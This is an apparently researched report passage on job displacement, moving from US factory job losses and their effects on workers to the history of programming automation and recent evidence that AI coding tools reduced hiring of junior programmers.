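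Trade as a whole may account for more than a quarter of the job losses. Other studies in Houseman's review attribute 13% of the jobs lost between 1993 and 2011 to multinational companies that moved parts production abroad, and 1.5 million lost jobs between 1995 and 2008 to a strong dollar, which made American goods expensive. These estimates can't be added together because they overlap. For example, a company that moves production of a part to China also adds to Chinese imports.

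### How much automation can explain

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of factory job losses that automation caused. Subtracting the losses caused by Chinese imports from the total still leaves those caused by other trade, outsourcing, recessions and changes in what people buy, along with those caused by automation.

An industry that automates successfully should produce more with fewer people, as makers of transport equipment did. But *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Fort, Pierce and Schott, 2018) finds that output and employment both fell in 52% of 473 detailed manufacturing industries between 2000 and 2007, compared with 23% between 1977 and 2000. Automation alone would not normally reduce an industry's output, so the increase suggests that trade became a more important cause of job losses.

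Houseman reviews two direct studies of automation's effects. In the first, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues examined whether industries that invested heavily in information technology replaced workers with it. Excluding computer makers, productivity in these industries did not grow unusually fast in the 2000s, when most of the jobs disappeared. Where their productivity did grow quickly, output fell and employment fell even faster.

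In the second study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared places where many people did routine manual work, the easiest kind to automate, with places that faced Chinese competition. In places with a lot of routine work, the kinds of jobs people did changed, but total employment did not fall. The effects of automation in factories were greatest in the 1980s and had largely faded by the 2000s.

Fort and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate the job losses caused by trade from those caused by automation, because trade can lead to automation. Their example is Marlin Steel, a small Baltimore company whose workers made wire baskets for bagel shops on 1950s equipment. Chinese competition pushed it close to insolvency in 2001. It has since spent $5.5 million on automation, and now employs more people and exports to China. If a rival basket maker closed, it might have lost its customers because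 of Chinese competition, Marlin's automation or both.

Automation probably contributed to the long decline in manufacturing's share of American jobs, which began in 1953. It does not explain why the number of factory jobs collapsed after 2000, since there is no sign that factories automated faster in that decade. Trade had a great deal to do with the loss of eight million factory jobs, so forecasters who compare AI with that loss are attributing too much of it to automation. What happened to the workers is a better precedent, because losing a long-held job harms workers whatever the cause.

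### What displaced workers lost

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan carried out the classic study of displaced workers in 1993. They followed long-time employees in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers got into difficulty. Houseman reports that in the long run these workers earned 25% less on average than before.

Later research found similar losses. Till von Wachter, Jae Song and Joyce Manchester used national Social Security records to compare people who had been through a mass layoff with similar workers who had not. The laid-off workers earned 30% less at first and were still earning 20% less 15 to 20 years later.

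Losses of 20% to 30% a year add up to at least a full year's pay within five years for a displaced worker. Bessen and colleagues estimate that Dutch workers whose firms automated lost about a tenth of a year's pay over five years, but that average includes the majority who kept their jobs. The American studies cover only workers who lost their jobs, in all kinds of industries and for all kinds of reasons.

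Workers also suffer larger losses when they lose their jobs during a recession or in a place where jobs are already scarce. Most American factory job losses happened in these conditions. Houseman adds that a local economy can absorb a modest loss of jobs fairly quickly, but a large loss can depress it for decades. She cites an estimate that each factory job in a city supports 1.6 jobs outside manufacturing.

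Displaced workers' health suffered too. Fort and colleagues cite Sullivan and von Wachter's finding that deaths spiked among long-serving workers who had lost their jobs in Pennsylvania's steel industry in the 1980s. They also cite Pierce and Schott's finding that deaths from drug overdoses and similar causes rose in the places most exposed to freer trade with China, relative to other places. The steel study is better evidence that job loss itself is dangerous because it followed the people who had lost their jobs, while some of those who died in the regional study may never have worked in a factory.

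### Places recovered but their workers did not

In their 2025 study, Autor and colleagues used tax and payroll records to follow individuals as well as places, so they could check whether the people who lost factory jobs were the ones who got the new jobs.

The table gives their estimates of the changes since 2000 in zones whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average. Each change is relative to less exposed zones and is given as a percentage of the working-age population in 2000.

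| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |

By 2019 these places had lost about one factory job in seven because of the imports, but they had gained even more jobs outside factories. The share of working-age adults with a job was still about one percentage point lower than it would have been without the imports.

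Both results can be true because the population grew. For example, a town with 1,000 working-age adults, 750 of them employed, might gain 40 adults and 21 jobs. Employment would rise to 771, but the share of adults in work would fall from 75% to 74.1%.

Most of the new jobs went to young people starting work and to immigrants taking their first American job. Women accounted for about three-quarters of the net increase. Few former factory workers moved into the growing industries. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or to take a lower-paid job outside manufacturing, especially if they had no degree and had earned little to begin with. Most did not stop working permanently, but Autor and colleagues find that their earnings never fully recovered.

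Factory workers in the exposed places were also less likely than others to take a job in another zone, although economists had expected them to move away. Autor and colleagues describe them as ageing in place while the community around them changed.

The study also casts doubt on Boustan and colleagues' inference that American metalworkers moved into other industries. They based it on local job totals, which can recover fully even if the workers who lost their jobs don't get the new ones.

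More than half of the decline in factory jobs consisted of jobs in well-paying industries that young people would otherwise have entered. Young workers gained about as many jobs in well-paying industries outside manufacturing, but that entire increase went to graduates, while the young people who missed out on factory work had no degree.

### The lost factory pay premium

Factories had been one of the few places where Americans without a degree could earn high pay. In 2000, 40% of factory workers without a four-year degree were in the top third of all earners, compared with 23% of such workers in other industries.

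To check whether factories paid more only because they employed more capable people, Autor and colleagues used estimates of each industry's pay premium, which is how much more it pays than other industries would pay the same worker. In 2000, 83% of factory workers without a degree worked in an industry with an above-average premium, compared with 37% of workers without a degree outside manufacturing. By 2019 the figures were 88% and 33%, so the remaining factory jobs were still comparatively good.

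The premium explains why a displaced worker can lose so much pay without losing any ability. A machine operator who becomes a shop assistant loses the premium and has no use for skills that only the old employer needed.

More than half of the new jobs in the exposed places were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, supermarkets, restaurants and hotels. All of the net growth was in industries with below-average pay premiums, and most of it was in jobs with earnings in the bottom third. Job counts would therefore show a full recovery in places where the typical new job was worse than the typical lost one.

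### Retraining and other help

The main federal programme for these workers was Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962. It paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits, but only for people whose job losses the Labor Department attributed to foreign trade. Workers who lost their jobs to automation did not qualify, so officials had to decide whether trade or automation had caused the losses, a distinction economists also find hard to make. The programme lapsed in July 2022, and the department stopped approving new groups of workers.

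Autor and colleagues conclude from recent studies that tariffs have done little to reduce joblessness in the places that lost factories. They see a better case for investing directly in those places, but few studies have tested whether that works.

The most encouraging evidence comes from programmes that train people for particular industries that are already hiring. Quartz reports that in trials, two such programmes, WorkAdvance (evaluated by the non-profit MDRC) and Project QUEST, raised earnings by 11% to 40%, and the gains lasted well beyond the end of training. Project QUEST trained people for health-care jobs, and nine years after enrolling they were earning over $5,000 a year more than they would have otherwise.

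A gain of that size would make up about half the loss of a worker whose pay had fallen 20% from $50,000. But both programmes were for people on low incomes, not specifically for displaced factory workers, and a 55-year-old steelworker has fewer years to benefit from a new qualification than a 30-year-old trainee. This kind of training also depends on another industry having vacancies. It worked for Project QUEST because hospitals and clinics needed staff.

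## How programming was automated before AI

Programmers have been automating parts of their own work since the 1950s, so forecasters can draw on that history as well as on factories. People repeatedly predicted that new tools and methods would let firms employ fewer programmers, or less skilled ones. Employment in the field grew anyway, though one official category of programmer shrank by about three-quarters between 2000 and 2022.

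### What a compiler does

A computer carries out only simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place in memory to another. Until the mid-1950s, programmers wrote almost all programs as long lists of such instructions. A compiler is a program that produces the list automatically from formulas and commands that people can read more easily.

IBM released a compiler for a language called Fortran in 1957. The team that built it, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, gave this line as an example:

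`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

The line finds a solution of the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. One asterisk means "multiply", two mean "raise to the power of", and `SQRTF` takes a square root. If A is 1, B is −6 and C is 8, the computer has to go through these steps:

1. Divide B by 2, which gives −3, and keep the result.
2. Multiply −3 by itself to get 9.
3. Multiply A by C to get 8, and subtract it from 9 to get 1.
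4. Take the square root of 1, which is 1.
5. Subtract −3 from 1 to get 4.
6. Divide 4 by A and store the answer, 4, as ROOT.

Without a compiler, a programmer had to write out every step in evaluating an equation and choose where in memory to keep each intermediate result. Fortran let the programmer write the equation in one line, but the programmer still had to know which equation the problem called for.

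### What Fortran did to the cost of code

John Backus, who led the Fortran project, had an economic reason for proposing it. A computer centre's programmers cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging (finding and correcting mistakes) took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that his team wrote in a 1954 report that Fortran should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a claim he came to regard as "hopelessly optimistic".

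By 1957 the team more modestly expected coding and debugging to take less than a fifth of the previous effort. In one early job, a programmer wrote 47 lines of Fortran in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions. The programmer estimated that writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days. But the first results were wrong, and the programmer had to study them to find the faulty line.

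Fortran's makers chose that example themselves, so better evidence comes from the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs for other companies and kept careful records of its costs. Backus (1958) reports in *Automatic Programming* that a working instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with Fortran as without it. Customers therefore had to order roughly four times as much code to keep the same number of programmers busy.

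In the early 1950s there were 2,000 to 4,000 jobs in computing. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) reports that by 1967 the United States had at least 100,000 programmers and an immediate need for 50,000 more. *Fortune* magazine described programming as probably the country's best-paid technological occupation.

Compilers explain only part of the growth in demand for software. Computers became almost 100 times more powerful in the first half of the 1960s while hardware costs fell, so businesses bought many more of them and needed software for each new use. Compilers also made some ambitious programs practical. Researchers writing a program to prove geometry theorems told Backus that it would have been virtually impossible without Fortran.

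### The hope of doing without programmers

Supporters of "automatic programming", as it was then called, hoped that computer users would write their own programs. Scientists would use Fortran, and business people would use COBOL, a later language for commercial software. General Electric claimed that its G-WIZ compiler would let managers program for themselves. IBM advertised another language, PL/I, with a miniskirted young woman named Susie Meyers who had never programmed. The trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1975) was still describing new tools for non-programmers, and listed executives among the possible users.

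Ensmenger finds that Fortran and COBOL raised programmers' status. Early textbooks had divided the work between a planner, usually a male scientist, who designed the calculation, and a low-status coder, usually a woman, who translated it for the machine. The division broke down almost immediately, because coders kept having to revisit the mathematics and diagnose faults in the machine. During the 1950s most companies stopped distinguishing between the two roles. When compilers took over much of the translation, programmers had more time for analysis and design.

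The computer scientist Willis Ware estimated in 1965 that analysing and defining the problem took at least half of all programming hours, and he argued that no improvement in programming languages would shorten that thinking. But some of the old craft disappeared. Backus (1976) remembered programming in the early 1950s as "really fun" because people needed so much ingenuity to fit a program into a tiny memory and make it run fast enough.

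### Software factories

By the late 1960s programmers were scarce and expensive, and large projects often ran late. At a NATO conference in 1968, Douglas McIlroy of AT&T compared programmers to crofters, or small farmers, and called for mass production of standard software parts. Several companies then tried to organize programming like manufacturing.

The best-documented American attempt was at System Development Corporation (SDC), a military software contractor. In the mid-1970s it opened a "Software Factory" for about 200 programmers in Santa Monica, California. Managers at customers' sites wrote the specifications, and separate groups in the factory designed, coded and tested the programs. The factory handled about ten projects. In *The Software Factory*, Cusumano (1992) reports managers' claims that all but one finished on time and within budget, but SDC never published data from the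 projects.

The factory stopped getting new work around 1978. Project managers preferred to build their own software, and the factory's programmers sat idle when the specification for a Los Angeles police system took at least a year longer than planned. SDC also worked on so many kinds of computer that it could rarely reuse code. One manager told Cusumano that it was easier to write a piece of code again "than to go find it" (*System Development Corporation*, 1988). The programmers eventually moved back to the customers' sites.

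Japanese companies persisted longer and had better results. Hitachi opened its Software Works in 1969, and Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu followed in the 1970s. At Toshiba, which made similar control systems for many power stations and factories, monthly output per person rose from 1,390 lines of code in 1976 to about 3,130 in 1985. Much of the gain came from reused code, which made up 13% of what Toshiba delivered in 1979 and 48% in 1985. If the share in 1976 was also 13%, the number of new lines each person wrote rose by only about a third.

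These factories still employed many programmers. Hitachi's two largest sites had about 11,000 software staff in 1991, including people from subsidiaries and subcontractors. Companies had adopted the system partly because they could not find enough skilled people, and demand was growing quickly. The software for a typical power station grew from a few hundred thousand lines in the mid-1970s to two million by the early 1980s.

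Fujitsu also found that it could not always separate design from coding, because many projects required close contact with the customer. As its tools improved, less experienced programmers could build complete systems, so the company gave them design work too.

### Kraft's claim that programmers were losing their skills

The sociologist Philip Kraft applied Braverman's deskilling thesis to software in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He argued that managers were breaking programming into simple, standard pieces so that cheaper workers, and eventually machines, could do it. A few programmers would advise management while most carried out other people's designs. His main example was structured programming, a set of rules for building programs from a few standard patterns. He called it "the software manager's answer to the conveyor belt".

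Many managers wanted to make programmers interchangeable, as Kraft said, but Ensmenger and Aspray argue in *Software as Labor Process* that he mistook the managers' hopes for what happened. If managers had succeeded, they would not have kept complaining for decades about shortages and dependence on talented individuals. In the 1960s about a quarter of programmers changed employers each year, and many avoided large government projects because the work was rigid and dull.

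Ensmenger and Aspray also cite Enid Mumford, who studied computer specialists in the early 1970s and found that the "job simplifiers" had made little progress. But Mumford's research came before Kraft's book, so it cannot rule out later deskilling. They also concede that historians know very little about the daily work of ordinary programmers. The case against Kraft is therefore stronger for the occupation as a whole than for people in the most routine jobs.

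### Offshoring in the 2000s

Offshoring moved programming to lower-paid workers abroad rather than to machines. It depended on separating specification from programming, as SDC had attempted, so that a programmer in Bangalore could work from a specification written in Chicago. The market-research firm Forrester Research predicted in *3.3 Million US Services Jobs To Go Offshore* (2002) that about 470,000 US computing jobs would move abroad by 2015. The economist Alan Blinder put computer programmers at the top of his ranking of offshorable occupations in *How Many US Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007).

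The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers" separately from "software developers", whom it used to call software engineers. The table gives approximate figures from its survey of employers.

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 530,000 | 330,000 | 130,000 |
| Software developers | 640,000 | 880,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Both | 1,170,000 | 1,210,000 | 1,670,000 |
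| Programmers' median pay | $57,600 | $71,400 | $97,800 |
| Developers' median pay | $68,000–70,000 | $88,000–94,000 | $127,300 |

The ranges cover two kinds of developer that the Bureau then counted separately. It also changed its definitions over the years, so small differences mean little.

American programming stagnated in the 2000s. The two occupations together gained only about 40,000 jobs in ten years. In 2001 the Bureau had projected that the number of software engineers would almost double by 2010 and the number of programmers would rise 16%. Programmers' median pay rose 24% over the decade, less than the 27% rise in prices, while developers' pay grew slightly faster than prices. Offshoring probably held back both jobs and pay, but so did the dot-com crash and the recession of 2007–09, and these totals don't show how much each contributed.

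### A change of jobs or a change of titles

Officially, programmers write and test code from specifications drawn up by developers or others, while developers analyse users' needs and design the software. The figures therefore seem to show routine coding disappearing as design work grows. But actual jobs do not divide so neatly, and Crane and Soto found when defining coding occupations that people who call themselves developers write a great deal of code.

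Surveys disagree about who is a programmer. Crane and Soto use a survey of households, in which programmers made up 0.288% of American employment in 2022, or roughly 450,000 people. That is more than three times the number employers reported. The employers' survey leaves out self-employed people, but too few programmers are self-employed to explain the gap.

The number of programming jobs lost limits how much of the growth in developer jobs could have come from retitling programmers. Between 2010 and 2022, employers reported about 200,000 fewer programmers and 650,000 more developers. Even if every lost programming job had become a developer job, about 450,000 developer jobs would still have been new. Between 2000 and 2010, however, there were 200,000 fewer programmers and 240,000 more developers, so retitling could account for most of the apparent growth in that decade.

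The totals also can't show what happened to the people who were programmers in 2000. Some probably became developers, whether or not their work changed. Others may have left the field while new graduates took the developer jobs, much as young people and immigrants took most of the new jobs in American towns that had lost factories.

### Whether growth will follow again

Earlier tools made code much cheaper, and programming kept growing over the long run, as optimists point out. But the tools left a large share of the work to people, who still had to decide what a program should do, design it and find out why it failed. SDC's engineers estimated in 1975 that coding and debugging made up only about 20% of the cost of developing software, so a tool that halved that work would have cut the total cost by about 10%.

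As in the chair workshop, the more of the work a tool does, the more demand has to grow to keep employment steady. Ware put analysis and design at half of programming time or more. If a tool did everything else, demand for software would have to double at most. If a tool did 90% of the work, demand would have to grow tenfold.

Coding agents can write, test and correct programs, so they take over some of the work that compilers left to people. Fortran also arrived when most businesses had no computer, which in Bessen's terms is the early stage of an industry, when lower prices bring in many new buyers. The growth after Fortran is good evidence that people will want more software when it gets cheaper, but much weaker evidence that producing it will take as many programmers.

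## AI coding tools and the hiring of programmers since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of Americans in coding jobs has kept growing, but much more slowly than before. Experienced programmers have mostly kept their jobs, while firms have hired fewer beginners. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI, because interest rates also rose and a pandemic hiring boom ended in 2022.

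### Slower growth in the number of coders

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, tracked employment in coding-intensive occupations up to the start of 2026. Before ChatGPT's release, the number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year, compared with 1.3% for all private employment. Afterwards it grew by about 1% a year.

The slowdown could have come from weaker demand in the industries that employ coders. More than 30% of coders work for firms that design computer systems for other companies. If those firms lose customers, they need fewer coders, but also fewer accountants and receptionists. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how many coders there would have been if coder employment had kept pace with other employment in each industry.

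Suppose half of all coders work for software contractors and half for banks. The contractors increase their other staff by 2% and the banks increase theirs by 4%, so coder employment should grow by 3%. If it grows by only 1%, the shortfall of 2 percentage points is specific to coders.

| Where coders work | Annual growth before ChatGPT | Annual growth after | Slowdown after removing industry trends |
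|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.2 points |
| Industries where over 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 3.6 points |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0 points |

In the industries with the most coders, growth in coder employment slowed by 6.2 percentage points, and industry-wide troubles account for a little over 40% of that. In other industries, adjusting for industry-wide conditions makes the slowdown look larger, because coder employment fell behind that of other workers, whose numbers were growing.

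Crane and Soto tried the method on bank tellers, whose work cash machines partly took over. The number of American tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980, but it would have risen sharply if tellers had kept their share of bank jobs. The method can therefore detect automation that a simple job count would miss. They also applied it to the jobs least exposed to AI and, in most versions of the test, found no clear change after ChatGPT's release.

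The result is less certain under other definitions of a coding occupation. When the group of occupations is about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still show a slowdown, but about half of them could be due to chance.

The timing is also ambiguous. The shortfall widened significantly only in mid-2024, a delay that is plausible if managers waited to see what the tools could do. But a statistical test for sudden changes finds one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that this change reflects the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI.

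A shortfall of 3% a year for three years, starting from 5.7 million coders, is about 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated that many jobs from the economy. Many people who would have become coders found other work, and some may use their coding skills in jobs with different titles. Employers also never created most of the missing jobs, since the number of coders was still rising.

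According to ADP Research, the research arm of the payroll company ADP, the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, but official surveys show strong growth over most of that period. ADP's figures are based on its customers' payrolls, so the difference may partly reflect which firms use its services.

Vacancies have begun to recover. Crane and Soto cite data from the jobs site Indeed showing that openings for software developers fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, then levelled off and rose slightly. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software listings had risen 15% by October 2026, but that senior and AI-related roles led the increase.

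### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on age comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which the three Stanford economists first released in 2025 and revised in August 2026. They used ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed group of firms. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could help with, and divided them into five groups. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives.

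Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The economists say that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, since 89 is 19% less than 110. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

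The 19% covers many occupations besides programming. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three economists work, publishes a monthly dashboard, based on similar data, with separate figures for software developers. In October 2026 it showed a large decline in employment since late 2022 among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Tech Times UK puts the fall in young developers' employment at 20%.

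When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, their estimate for young workers hardly changed, so programmers do not account for the overall result. Whatever is reducing the number of young developers seems to affect beginners in other office jobs exposed to AI too.

The decline came from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, which would not have happened if firms had been dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two other studies that also found fewer people entering junior roles. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used résumés and job postings, and Tucker, of the US Census Bureau, used government employment records.

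Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to AI, but showed no similar pattern where they mostly worked on tasks together with it. This distinction comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and classifies conversations by these two kinds of use. Coding agents take over whole tasks, so the finding suggests that they could be worse for beginners than assistants are.

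The ADP figures probably overstate the gap for the country as a whole. At the ADP firms, employment of young workers grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones between 2022 and 2024. In a large Census Bureau survey, the difference was 2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources are much closer in professional, information and financial services, which employ many programmers, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. But the ADP study follows a fixed group of firms, so it misses any young programmers who found work at new companies.

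Crane and Soto cite a more reassuring study from Denmark, in which Humlum and Vestergaard found that generative AI had little effect on workers' pay or employment. But small overall effects are compatible with a large fall in the hiring of beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford dashboard's sample in November 2022, so even a steep decline in their numbers would barely change total employment in the sample.

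### Firms that adopted GitHub Copilot

Most of these studies compare occupations without observing which firms used AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses records of which firms bought GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that GitHub began selling to large organizations in January 2023. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 firms that already stored their code on GitHub and that employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38% of American programmers. They matched GitHub's records to monthly hiring and departures at each firm, which the data company Revelio Labs estimates largely from LinkedIn profiles.

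Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that did not is misleading, because the buyers were larger and had hired unusually fast in 2021, so their hiring had further to fall when the boom ended. In such a comparison, Copilot appears to reduce hiring by 10% and increase the technical workforce by 7%, but both figures mostly reflect the earlier boom.

Raymond and Dillon needed something that affected when firms adopted Copilot but was unrelated to their hiring plans. They used the date each firm was due to review its existing GitHub contract, which GitHub and the firm had set before Copilot went on sale. A large company's lawyers, security staff and buyers all have to approve new software, and a scheduled review already brings them together. In the months before a review, about 4% of the firms without Copilot adopted it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review.

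Firms that reached their review early can therefore serve as a treatment group, with those still waiting as the control group. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting. The table shows how the two groups differed in other ways.

| Outcome a year after the review | Difference from firms still waiting |
|---|---|
| Technical workers hired | −7.6% |
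| Technical vacancies advertised | −14% |
| Technical workers leaving | +2.9% (could be chance) |
| Total technical workforce | −1.6% (could be chance) |
| Accountants hired | +3.6% (could be chance) |

The 7.6% is an average over all the firms that had a review, and the review did not change most of those firms' plans. Suppose 100 firms have a review and 20 of them adopt Copilot as a result. If total hiring falls by 7% and the other 80 firms hire as before, the 20 must have cut their hiring by about 35%. Raymond and Dillon do the calculation in logarithms with quarterly data and get 29%. For a typical firm, that means 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55.

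The size of this effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%. The 7.6% average is more reliable because calculating it does not involve dividing one uncertain estimate by another.

Several checks suggest that Copilot caused the fall. Contract reviews before 2023 had no effect on technical hiring, so annual budget cuts made at the same time as the reviews do not explain the fall. Hiring of accountants did not fall, though it probably would have in a general hiring freeze. Firms advertised fewer technical jobs but filled them as quickly as before, so they were not struggling to find candidates.

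The study found no change in the size of the workforce, but the fall in hiring could still be shrinking it. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of the workforce, which is too small a change for the study to detect. If the fall lasted two years, the workforce would be about 3.5% smaller without any extra dismissals.

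#### Junior software engineers lost the most openings

Raymond and Dillon also asked which technical jobs firms stopped filling. They used an AI model to estimate, from pre-Copilot job descriptions, how much of each role consisted of coding. The estimates were 47% for software engineers, 19% for infrastructure engineers and 7% for systems engineers.

Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, including interns and trainees. They did not clearly reduce hiring of junior workers in roles with less coding. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits went into the four roles with the most coding, and the estimates imply that adoption lowers that share to 52%.

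Hiring of experienced software engineers did not clearly fall either. The estimated decline is about 15%, but this could be due to chance. Firms did become choosier. Within a year of the review, the experienced engineers they hired had held their first degree for 1.3 years longer, and the share with a postgraduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms hired fewer experienced engineers from outside but filled as many posts as before with their own staff.

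One explanation is that a beginner's coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job. A senior engineer can describe a small, self-contained piece of code to an AI assistant instead of assigning it to a junior colleague. The senior engineer's own coding is harder to hand over because it involves designing the system and taking responsibility for the result. In experiments, beginners often gain the most speed from AI, so these results also show that making workers more productive does not necessarily make firms want more of them.

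Raymond and Dillon found no sign that firms shifted hiring to India. The estimated fall was slightly larger there, but the margin of error was far larger than the difference. AI assistants could have affected programmers in India more than those at headquarters, either by helping them understand unfamiliar code or by replacing the well-specified work that companies send abroad.

Raymond and Dillon compare their results to the German robot study, in which existing workers stayed but there were fewer openings for new entrants. Their evidence covers only large, established employers, which averaged 47 years old and about 8,000 staff. Beginners these firms turned away may have found jobs at smaller ones. Existing workers could also lose indirectly, since fewer openings elsewhere make it harder for them to bargain for higher pay.

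### How much other causes can explain

Technical hiring at the 5,414 firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. The estimated effect of Copilot happens to be the same size, but only some of the firms had adopted it. Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share of the decline in three ways.

- Copilot accounts for 10% if every firm experienced only the average effect of having a contract review.
- It accounts for 19% if the larger effect applies only to adopters whose decision depended on the review.
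- It accounts for 51% if every firm that adopted Copilot cut hiring as sharply as those firms did.

Even on the last assumption, about half of the decline had other causes. Hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot's launch to large firms, and also fell by a third at firms that never adopted Copilot.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed the rates for the decline in entry-level jobs. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that rates affect total employment but doubt that higher rates explain why beginners lost so much more than other workers. Construction jobs are among the most sensitive to interest rates but have little exposure to AI. The gap between young workers in more and less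 AI-exposed occupations also kept widening after rates peaked.

The August revision tests several explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 lagged in the most exposed occupations compared with the least exposed. These estimates come from firms with records back to 2018.

| Comparing occupations with similar | Gap in employment growth since November 2022 |
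|---|---|
| No adjustment | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Amount of remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (could be chance) |

The interest-rate test may miss the effect of rates on software firms that depend on investors, because its measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects how rates affect industries that make goods.

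The American software industry's workforce grew by 10.4% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then stopped growing. Crane and Soto find that employment in the industries with the most coders is now at the level their pre-pandemic growth would have predicted. This is strong evidence that a correction after pandemic over-hiring explains much of the slowdown in those industries, but the correction does not explain why coders' share of the workforce fell.

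Over-hiring also does not easily explain the gap in young people's employment between occupations. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. A correction to over-hiring should have ended there, but young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has since fallen about 17 points further relative to the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still caution that these early movements make it hard to isolate AI's effect, and they cite research that found exposed jobs deteriorating before ChatGPT.

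From 2022, American companies had to spread the tax deduction for research spending, which usually includes programmers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it immediately. This made programmers more expensive to employ. Studies disagree about whether companies cut research in response. Programmer employment also slowed in industries that do little software research, so the tax change is unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown.

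Remote work may make it harder for experienced staff to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler studied online profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data and found that it accounts for much less. The disagreement seems to come from the different data.

**The supply of graduates.** A surplus of computing graduates could explain why many of them can't find programming jobs, but not by itself why fewer young people have such jobs, because more applicants don't reduce the number of openings. A shortage of graduates could explain that decline, and for a time young developers' pay did rise somewhat faster than older developers', as it would if recruits were scarce. But young developers' average pay would also rise if firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, and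 a shortage doesn't easily explain why firms that adopted Copilot advertised fewer jobs.

Poorer preparation among graduates is a harder explanation to rule out. The pandemic disrupted their schooling, and the gap falls from 18 points to 9 when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. They point out that this adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, because language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. If so, the true gap is closer to 18 points. It is not possible to tell from the data which interpretation is right.

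AI therefore probably explains part of the fall in junior hiring, and the Copilot study is the best evidence of this. The larger gaps in the payroll data are a less reliable measure of AI's effect. No study has established how many programming jobs the United States has lost because of AI.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Data on departures provide little evidence that AI has caused mass layoffs of programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that separations fell. Raymond and Dillon found no clear increase at firms that reached a review, though their estimate can't rule out an increase of up to about 12%. It also combines dismissals with resignations, so a fall in resignations could hide a rise in layoffs.

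A company's own explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause. A firm that hired too many programmers in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Outsiders can rarely check this, because they would need to know which tasks the dismissed workers did and whether AI now does them.

Employers have also expected more job cuts from AI than they later reported. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two annual surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the second, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The surveys cover all kinds of work, and the respondents may have differed between years, but the results suggest that many predicted cuts did not happen.

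Some layoffs may still be due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and colleagues, who studied unemployment claims in California and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

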